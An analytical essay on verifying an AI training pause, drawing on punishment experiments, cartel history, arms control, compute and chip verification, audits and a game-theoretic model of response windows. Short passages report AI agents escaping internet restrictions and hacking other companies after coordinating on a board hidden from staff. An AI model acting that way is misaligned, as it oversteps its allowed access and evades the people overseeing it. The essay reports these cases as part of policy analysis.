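It is easy to trust noisy evidence too much. In the quarterly example, a breach sets off an alarm with probability 7/8 and an innocent quarter does so with probability 1/8, so one might expect an alarm to be right seven times in eight. But suppose A thinks that B breaches in one quarter out of twenty. The chance that an alarm is true is then

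(0.05 × 7/8) / (0.05 × 7/8 + 0.95 × 1/8) = 27%

Most alarms come from quarters in which B kept the pause, because those quarters are much more common. If the false alarm rate were 1.25%, the chance that an alarm reflects a real violation would rise to 79%. The share of alarms that are false grows as B keeps the pause more faithfully.

### Punishing on doubtful evidence

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) tested how people punish on unreliable evidence. In Bonn, 192 people played ten rounds of a public goods game, a group version of the prisoner's dilemma, in fixed groups of four. Each round, players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token in it. Players then saw a signal of what each of the others had contributed. Depending on the session, the signal was right 100%, 90% or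 50% of the time, and otherwise it showed a random number. In most sessions, players could then spend up to 10 extra tokens on punishment, and each token spent took three from the player being punished.

| Signal accuracy | Punishment possible? | Contribution (out of 20) | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 35.5 |
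| 50% | No | 8.8 | 35.3 |

Earnings are net of punishment given and received. They would be 30 tokens if nobody contributed or punished, and 42 if everyone contributed everything. When signals were 90% accurate, contributions were nearly twice as high as without punishment, but punishment cancelled the whole gain in earnings. When signals were 50% accurate, players earned about 4 tokens less than players with equally poor signals who could not punish. They could have avoided most of that loss by not punishing.

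Grechenig and colleagues found that players punished on 13% of occasions when the signals were always right and on 25% when the signals were right half the time, though each punishment was then a little milder. They had expected people to punish less when they doubted the evidence. The result is compatible with the weaker retaliation that Kayaba and colleagues found under noise, because in both experiments people's responses depended less on what the signal showed when it was less reliable.

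Punishment also had opposite effects on the guilty and the innocent. After being punished, people who had contributed less than average gave more, but those who had contributed the average or more gave about half a token less for each punishment point.

*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) tested whether a longer game or a harsher punishment would help. In Sydney, 339 people played 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, a player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which gave each group member 10. In half the conditions, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing in the public record as a refusal. A refusal never appeared as a contribution, so the false alarm rate was 10% and the detection rate 100%. Regular punishment took three tokens from its target for each token the punisher spent, and strong punishment took six.

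| Punishment available | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, 10% errors | Net earnings, accurate record | Net earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With errors and regular punishment, players earned 19.1 tokens a round, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. They also earned about 3 tokens less than players who could not punish. That 3-token difference was statistically significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regressions but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. With strong punishment, players earned about as much as those who could not punish, because many more people contributed and there were fewer refusals to contribute for others to punish.

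Players could see when the record had wrongly listed them as refusing to contribute. Those who were then punished reacted less negatively than other punished contributors, but they were still less likely to contribute in the next round. A developer that knew its rival had acted on a false alarm might likewise become less willing to keep the pause.

In both experiments, players could not identify group members from one round to the next, so they could not keep a record of anyone's past or wait for a second alarm about the same person. The losses therefore come from acting on single alarms. Waiting for repeated alarms might have worked better with the same evidence.

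Requiring several people to agree before anyone is punished might also help. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that punishment by majority vote raised both cooperation and payoffs, even with imperfect monitoring, mainly because fewer contributors were punished. But Van Miltenburg and colleagues found no such benefit from requiring agreement in groups of six. Two rival governments can't decide by majority vote whether to act on an alarm, but each could require several of its own agencies to agree before it responded.

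### A cartel that counted wagons but could not see prices

The Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railways, seems to have suffered from both false punishment and missed cheating. From 1880 to 1886 it set the price of carrying grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Its consultant, Albert Fink, had people count the wagons leaving Chicago, as Ellison (2022) explained in a lecture at MIT. The members therefore knew how much grain each railway carried but not what it really charged, so a railway could cheat by offering shippers a secret discount.

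In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data to test whether the railways switched between collusion and price wars. According to figures in Ellison's lecture, the price averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds when the railways cooperated and 16 cents during price wars, which took up more than a quarter of all weeks.

Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for what triggered the price wars. A secret discount attracts cargo, so he tested whether wars followed weeks in which one railway had an unusual share of the traffic or total traffic was unexpectedly high. High traffic seemed to make a war somewhat more likely. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, added data from the grain markets. They found that unusual market shares did not explain the wars,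 which instead followed unexpected movements in New York grain prices. If they are right, the railways punished one another for events that none of them had caused. Ellison estimated that price wars lasted about 14 weeks on average.

Some members probably cheated as well. Ellison found suggestive evidence of secret price cuts in periods when traffic was higher than ordinary demand would explain. The cartel's responses also look too weak to have prevented them. In his lecture, he reckoned that a railway could gain 10% in market share by cheating while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percent. Fink may have been too hesitant, or relied on a better signal that Ellison's data did not capture. It is hard to tell which from only 8 to 11 price wars. Heavy traffic could also come from either strong demand or secret discounts, and Fink had the same difficulty telling them apart.

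When evidence is weak, a party can often punish the innocent and still miss cheating. Suppose A ends the pause at the first alarm, and each quarterly review has a false alarm rate of 1/8 and a detection rate of 1/2. Even if the other side complies throughout, A has a 66% chance of ending the pause within two years. If the other side does cheat for one quarter, that quarter's review has a 50% chance of missing it.

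Other cartels relied less on price wars. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies and found that successful cartels invested in monitoring, for example through joint sales agencies or regular reports. It also found that price wars often grew out of bargaining over changed conditions, so some of the railways' price wars may have had little to do with suspected cheating.

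In *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied detailed notes on the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners. The refiners used the meetings partly to make sure that nobody mistook an innocent action for cheating. Some cheated anyway, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent.

### Cheating where nobody measures

The railways' wagon counters could not detect a discount, and a party to a pause would look for similar gaps in monitoring. Suppose an inspectorate detects 7/8 of breaches when it tests its methods on the kinds it knows about. B then finds a way of training that sets off an alarm only 1/4 of the time. The false alarm rate is still 1/8, so a breach now raises the chance of an alarm by 12.5 percentage points instead of 75. To deter the same breach, A would have to threaten a loss six times as large.

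If A doesn't know that anything has changed, quiet reviews will reassure it too much. If A begins with a 20% suspicion that B is breaching, one quiet review should lower that to about 18%, but A will lower it to 3% if it still believes that it detects 7/8 of breaches. An innocent party would set off as many false alarms as before.

A breach is easier to hide when forbidden and permitted activities look alike. *Dual Use Deception*, an article on technologies with both military and civilian uses, calls the ease of telling the two apart "distinguishability". Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. From outside a data centre, training an AI model and running it for customers can look just as similar.

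The sugar refiners dealt with this by making their business practices more alike, so that a price cut would stand out. The parties to a pause could similarly agree on how data centres must operate, which would make some breaches harder to disguise.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Closer inspection would fill some of these gaps, but it would also show inspectors more than whether a breach has occurred. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage and breaks the deal to exploit it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

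In their model, B can secretly invest in arms at a cost k, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. A deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where τ is the chance that A's own intelligence detects an attempt. S is the value that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most that A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be once armed than after being caught and punished. The left side is the reward that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

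If δ is close to 1, λ = 10%, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, then τ must be at least 44%. If A's spies and satellites would detect only 20% of attempts, the deal needs inspections. These raise the detection rate, but they may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's. A might then do better by using against B what it had learned than by keeping the deal.

The model assumes that there are no false alarms and that A finds out at once when B succeeds. If a secret advance in AI stayed hidden, A would need a higher detection rate to deter it.

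Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq had no forbidden weapons programme to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

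An AI developer could also lose a lot from inspection, since a rival that learned its training methods could use them once the pause ended. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, draws on Coe and Vaynman's argument. It adds that some arms control has depended on both sides accepting parity, and that rivals may not accept it in an AI race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly.

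Some later work is less pessimistic. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Some of these agreements allow intrusive inspections. According to New Books Network's summary of the book, political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreement possible. According to a War on the Rocks article, rivals have reached agreements even when relations were tense, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

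Better design can also reduce what an inspection reveals. The most successful agreement between the wars limited only the building of large warships, which states could verify by espionage without inspections, but such a deal leaves everything else unrestricted. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi propose that the United States and Russia begin with a transparency scheme for empty warhead storage sites, where there would be no warhead to expose. The parties to an AI pause could likewise start with data centres they had shut down. This would reveal little about their methods, but it would not show what they were doing at the sites still running. At running sites, an inspectorate that reported only its verdict would protect secrets, but each side would have less chance to notice the inspectorate's mistakes.

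### Leniency without detection and strictness without accuracy

If none of these measures makes the evidence reliable, a party has to choose which kind of failure to risk. The table compares poor evidence (a 25% false alarm rate and a 50% detection rate) with good evidence (1.25% and 87.5%). Reviews are quarterly and errors are independent.

| Evidence | A responds to | Chance that A ends an innocent pause within two years | Chance that a continuous breach gets no response within a year |
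|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | the first alarm | 90% | 6% |
| Poor | two alarms in a row | 32% | 50% |
| Good | the first alarm | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Good | two alarms in a row | 0.1% | 4% |

When evidence is poor, the strict rule nearly always ends a pause that B was keeping, and the lenient rule gives B an even chance of training for a year unopposed. Grechenig and colleagues recommend a high standard of proof for sanctions, arguing that people are too ready to punish when in doubt. But if hardly any breach meets the standard, the threat of sanctions no longer deters. Sousa (2010) found that punishment did not promote cooperation when it was unlikely to be enforced and free-riders often escaped it.

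Wrongly restarting is also easier to notice and correct than wrongly staying paused. If A restarts its training by mistake, everyone can see that the pause has broken down, and the two sides can try to restore it, although they may never agree on who was at fault. But nothing appears to be wrong when A stays paused by mistake, so it may keep trusting a rule that has already failed.

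## How well can an AI pause be monitored today?

The quarterly example assumed a false alarm rate and a detection rate. Nobody appears to have measured either rate for any kind of evidence about an AI pause. So far there are only methods already used for other purposes, designs that nobody has built, and a few estimates of how well those designs might work.

In November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. It discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Broadly, oversight relies on people who examine records and ask questions, proof relies on technical checks of a specific claim, and infrastructure means the chips and data centres. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

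Oversight looks the most mature, because outside evaluators have already worked inside at least one leading company. For infrastructure, anyone with satellite images can watch a data centre now, but chips that reliably report their own use are still a proposal. Proofs that cover a whole frontier training run remain a research problem.

| Evidence | Possible cause of a false alarm | Possible cause of a miss | Use so far |
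|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Mistakes in sorting or adding up work | Omissions or lies | Companies publish some figures |
| Audits | A project with an ambiguous purpose | Work outside the auditor's access | One detailed assessment of Anthropic |
| Staff disclosures | An employee who sees only part of a project | Few people know, or they keep quiet | Staff have spoken out on safety, but not to verify a pause |
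| Energy use and satellite images | Heavy customer use | A small training run in a large data centre | Researchers estimate the size of data centres |
| Chip counts | Lost records, or chips in storage | Smuggled, rented or secretly made chips | Analysts estimate sales and stocks |
| Inspection of data centres | Unfamiliar but permitted work | Training at another site | No US–China agreement provides for it |
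| Records of training runs | Gaps in the logs | A run that the company never logged | Companies keep logs, but rivals do not see them |
| Hardware that proves what it computed | A faulty chip or tamper sensor | Compromised or unregistered chips | Designs and some components |

### Reports, auditors and staff

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the share of the company's AI research done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. A company that trained a model in breach of a pause would probably keep it internal, so a report with that scope could be accurate and still omit it.

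In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a report for checking whether a company is slowing down. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours and, for research jobs, the code and data. It would then separate the jobs that advance AI capabilities from the rest and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, a company that is not slowing down uses about two-thirds of its computing power for capabilities research, compared with 20% for one that is.

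The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company counts as harmless, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 2% of the computing power used for all such projects went to forbidden work, one report would have a 45% chance of including some of it, and six reports over a quarter would have a 97% chance. Someone would still have to recognise the forbidden work from the company's own description.

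Dean and Larsen judge this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. A company could rent chips that do not appear in its log, or label capabilities research as something else, and its staff might do either unintentionally. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. No auditor has tested that estimate, and the 6% figure is neither a false alarm rate nor a detection rate.

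Auditors would also need a definition of forbidden work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let harmful work through. That should reduce missed violations, and it need not cause more false alarms if companies know the definition in advance. But it makes a pause harder to keep, because companies must also give up some harmless work.

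The closest existing example of such an audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Even an auditor with close access can therefore reach the wrong verdict.

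Staff may know about a breach that no report mentions, but they can only disclose it if they have noticed it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that before OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July, they had worked together for months, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. Secret projects should also need fewer people as AI does more of the research, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers.

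### Records of training runs

A company can save copies of a model at intervals during training, together with the code and data. An inspector can then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that each leads from one copy to the next. Different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the check needs some tolerance to avoid false alarms. Too much tolerance leaves room for cheating. Even a perfect check covers only the runs the company has declared.

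Simpler records might be enough for some agreements. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. Outsiders could not see this acceleration until OpenAI released the data, about nine months after it began.

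A limit on loss could cause both false alarms and misses, as data that Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published for Anthropic in December make clear. The capability scores below, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported from Kaplan's post, combine results from many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
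|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The difference came from later training, which barely changes the loss. Kaplan would combine loss data with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies to check the results.

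Companies could also manipulate the loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, whose measured loss would be infinite however capable it was. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than nothing, because a third party could improve it over time.

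### Why computing power is a weakening signal

Many proposals for verifying a pause rely on monitoring computing power, since chips and data centres are harder to hide than ideas. But Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. A monitor who believed those estimates would look for training runs larger than the real ones, and could miss a smaller run that mattered.

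*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. A reply notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have used more. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A rough calculation suggests that such a run would be hard to detect. If a recent chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 13,000 chips for three months. At around 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 26 megawatts, or about 5% of the power of a 500-megawatt data centre. Ordinary changes in customer use could easily hide that much. If Dean and Larsen's 6% error is a share of total computing power, a company with 500,000 such chips could conceal 30,000 of them, enough to finish the same run in under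 six weeks. A secret programme would need more computing power than this, because researchers also use chips for experiments before the main run.

The number of chips needed for a given result also falls over time, though researchers disagree about how fast. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the best-known earlier study found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, which looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included later training, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold.

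| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips for the same three-month run, one year later |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | about 4,300 |
| 6-fold | about 2,100 |
| 16-fold | about 800 |
| 60-fold | about 210 |

These figures are for matching an existing capability. A party that wanted a decisive lead would have to go further, and progress should slow if a pause restricts research as well as training. If the pause restricts only training, better methods would accumulate unused. Larsen and colleagues warn that others could steal these methods, or that a company that broke the agreement could use them to quickly reach the level it would have reached without the pause.

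Chip counts would therefore have to become more precise each year to give the same protection. They also give only an upper limit on what a party could train. If the pause lets companies keep serving customers, they have a legitimate use for all their chips, so even a perfect count would not show whether a party was cheating. An inspector inside the data centre could check which jobs were running, but would need access to software that the company considers secret, and would learn nothing about undeclared sites.

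### Chips that report on their own use

Hardware could help with that problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a small security processor to each AI chip, in a tamper-detecting enclosure. The processor would let others verify claims about what the chip had computed, and could also enforce rules about what it may compute in future. Under a pause, a data centre's operator might prove to a rival that its chips had only run existing models, without revealing its code or its customers' data.

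Parts of a system for monitoring a pause exist, including security modules and open-source designs for trusted chips. Aarne and Petrie think countries could scale up a basic version fairly quickly, but that existing commercial products are often not secure enough. Manufacturers designed them for uses with less at stake and hurried them to market. A government might also fear that its rival had hidden a weakness in the design, as people have suspected the US National Security Agency of doing with two encryption standards.

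One remedy is to put two processors on each chip, one supplied by each side, and shut the chip down if their outputs disagree. Neither side could then cheat using only its own processor. But an ordinary fault in either processor might also shut the chip down and look like an attempt to cheat.

A party could evade such a system by compromising chips in the factory, tampering with them later, or secretly making or stockpiling chips without the security processor. It would need many chips to train a powerful model, a few to modify an existing model, and perhaps only one to steal a model.

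To catch sabotage in the factory, Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test a random sample of perhaps one chip in 1,000. If a party has compromised n chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (0.999)^n

The chance of catching a batch of compromised chips is 63% for 1,000 chips, almost 100% for the 13,000 in the example above, and only 19% for 210. The formula also assumes that the test always detects a compromised chip. If the test detected only half of them, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall to 39%. These figures cover one layer of a proposed system, so they do not estimate how often the whole system would detect a breach. Aarne and Petrie also expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations.

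### What outsiders could check about OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 did not depend on what its rivals did, but it gives some idea of what they could have seen. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped training, evaluating and using tools with its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. The IANS report appeared on 27 September, more than halfway through the pause.

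Outsiders could check that OpenAI's products still worked and that it released no new frontier model during the pause. But both could also be true during normal business, since companies often go weeks without a major release. Energy use probably wouldn't have shown whether the company had paused either, because the pause covered only the most capable models and the company could have given the idle chips other work. Even if every chip used for training had stood idle, a reviewer looking at the quarter's total would have seen training fall by only about 12%.

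An earlier pause raises the same difficulty. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. To check the pause, an outside observer would have had to tell a small permitted run from a large forbidden one. OpenAI wrote that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, so the public had to rely mainly on the company's word.

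Inside OpenAI the evidence is much better. The August post describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, adds that the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. These tools look for dangerous AI behaviour rather than breaches of an agreement, but they suggest that a company could prove much more about its training than it currently shows anyone.

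A rival could not have used the September pause as a reason to stop too unless it trusted OpenAI. If OpenAI had announced a pause but kept training, the public evidence would probably have looked much the same.

### What the White House auditors would reveal

Outside auditors are about to become more common in the United States. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

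If companies publish the results, a rival could learn whether an auditor found that another company's controls met the standard. That would help somewhat in a pause, because good controls make unauthorised training runs less likely. But a company with excellent controls can still decide to train a forbidden model, so an audit limited to controls would not reveal a deliberate breach. The auditors will also start work before the minimum standards are due, so two early audits with the same verdict may have tested different things.

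Companies are unlikely to see the evidence behind their rivals' audits. Anthropic's redactions in the METR assessment suggest that companies will let auditors publish conclusions but not details that could help competitors. This protects secrets, but each company would have to trust an auditor hired by its rival. A single auditor for all six companies, required to report breaches to all of them, would be closer to the public monitoring in the experiments.

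### Monitoring among US companies and between the United States and China

US companies could monitor one another with far more than satellite images, because they share a legal system and a government that could demand access to their records. Leicht and Singer suggest in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that evaluators inside each company could see its models, logs, processes and internal communications. Government agencies or the companies themselves could also investigate. Dean and Larsen want companies to report their use of computing power through channels where false statements are punished, such as financial disclosures.

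Lifland and colleagues argue that the US government could make its companies slow down now, with little preparation. One of their options would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. Auditors would not have to judge whether the research was really about safety, because publication would discourage companies from exploiting it to get ahead and would expose obvious cheating.

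For these companies, politics is a larger obstacle than technology. Leicht notes that not all of them support a slowdown, that President Trump had shown no interest in one by mid-September, and that antitrust law might stop them from coordinating. Six of them have since committed to auditors under the Accord, but not to a pause.

The United States and China lack most of the methods for monitoring each other that depend on access. Each government can use satellites, spies and estimates of the other's chips, which give the weakest evidence about what a data centre is computing. Neither is likely to let the other's evaluators read its developers' messages. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as fearmongering, though Singer thinks this position may change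 if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The two governments at least have a forum for discussing monitoring, since they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and security could disrupt those talks. Some Chinese researchers want the same kind of checks as their American counterparts. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, calls for scientists in both countries to work out independent checks that do not expose trade secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

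### The missing error rates

No one has measured how often these methods raise false alarms or detect breaches of an AI pause. The 63% for sampled chips is a calculation, and the 6% for audited reports is an estimate. Anthropic disclosed that public figures on training compute were typically too high, which is a partial check on those figures, but it does not show how often an observer would wrongly accuse a company or miss a breach.

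In the Tokyo experiment, players cooperated nearly twice as often when signals were 90% accurate as when they were 60% accurate. Audits of a willing US company might be closer to the 90% signal and satellite images of a Chinese data centre closer to the 60% signal, but that is a guess.

Researchers could replace some of the guesswork with trials. A company could hide harmless practice runs among its ordinary work, and auditors who did not know the timing could try to find them. The share they found would estimate the detection rate for that kind of breach, and the share of periods without a hidden run in which they raised an alarm would estimate the false alarm rate. Confirming a low rate takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below the 12.5% of the quarterly example, auditors would need to review 23 periods without a hidden run and raise no alarms. For the better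 rate of 1.25%, they would need about 240. With one review a quarter, that would take 60 years, so the parties would have to run the trials at many sites at once, preferably before a pause began.

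## How long can a party wait before answering an alarm?

A party could use measured error rates to decide how far to trust an alarm, but how long it can look for a second one depends on the response window, the time it has left to answer a violation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two governments that have both stopped making AI more capable but continue their safety research. One country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. Either could secretly restart, and the response window shrinks as the pause goes on.

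### What deters a secret advance

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the most powerful AI. The two split control equally if both comply or both race. A catastrophe destroys both values. Its chance is 10% if both comply, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, which gives these payoffs:

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
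|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and the other does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both keep the pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it stays paused while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Let m be the monitoring intensity, meaning the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a breach, and w the response window in months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If one comes in time, the other country restarts, since racing pays 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Both then get 1.0. If none comes in time, the country that broke the pause gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good when

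2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

which simplifies to m ≥ ξ/w, with ξ = ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The 2.2 is how much better a successful breakout is than a race, and the 1.5 is how much better cooperation is than a race.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so 0.032 findings a month is enough to deter cheating. At that rate, a country that cheated would have a 32% chance of being detected in time and a 68% chance of breaking out successfully. This deters because a successful breakout gains only 0.7 over cooperation, while a failed one loses 1.5. The expected gain and the expected loss are therefore both about 0.48.

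A government might not find that reassuring, because deterrence here depends on correctly judging how much the rival values control. If the rival valued it at 5 instead of 4, deterring it would take a 39% chance of detection. With a 32% chance, the rival would break out and have a good chance of succeeding. To limit the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, the two countries would need about six times as much monitoring.

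In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27m, where m is the average number of findings per month. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, which limits m to about 0.056, or one finding every 18 months on average. Even if the countries spent that much on the first day, a breakout would succeed about half the time. Deterrence requires a window of at least 0.383/m months, which is 6.89 months when m is at its limit. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than each country gains from the pause.

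### How the window shrinks during a pause

The window starts at 12 months, even though the follower is only six months behind, because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. As it catches up to a leader that has stopped, it has less left to learn and must rely on its own slower research.

Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both go on adding computing power. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. A follower that restarts later therefore has more chips and needs less time to reach the same target:

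| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The pause is worth keeping until month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds to month 31.8. After that, the scheduled end of Gan's 36-month pause comes before a breakout could succeed, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause cannot start.

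A fixed deadline for answering a breach can therefore be safe early in a pause but too late to help later on. If the follower began advancing secretly in the first weeks of the pause and the leader restarted ten months after that, the leader would still be ahead. If the secret advance began a year later, the same ten-month delay would let the follower overtake the leader before it restarted.

### What waiting for a second alarm costs

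Gan also considers a delay between a finding and the restart, which uses up part of the window. Each month of delay shortens the pause by about four months. The last date moves from month 18.9 to 14.8 with a one-month delay, and to 10.9 with a two-month delay.

Waiting for a second alarm has roughly the same effect as such a delay. In the quarterly example, with a detection rate of 7/8, requiring two alarms in a row added about 1.3 reviews to the expected wait. The dates below for the two-alarm rule are approximate. They come from adding that wait to the required window and finding the corresponding month in Gan's catch-up times.

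| A responds to | Added delay | Last date, baseline monitoring cost | Last date, half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first alarm | None | Month 18.9 | Month 31.8 |
| Two in a row, monthly reviews | 1.3 months | About month 14 | About month 29 |
| Two in a row, quarterly reviews | 3.9 months | About month 4 | About month 17 |

With quarterly reviews, leniency uses up nearly the whole pause unless monitoring becomes much cheaper. A detection rate of 1/2 would add four reviews instead of 1.3. The last date would then be about month 4 even with monthly reviews, and the pause could not start with quarterly reviews.

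The approximation uses the average delay. Allowing for variation in the delay moves the dates by little more than a month at most. The source of the second alarm matters far more. The table applies if, after one finding, A can look again at the next review with a 7/8 chance of detecting a real breach. If A instead had to wait for another of Gan's rare random findings, deterrence would take three times as much monitoring. The pause would then fail from the first day at the baseline cost, and last until about month 6 at half that cost.

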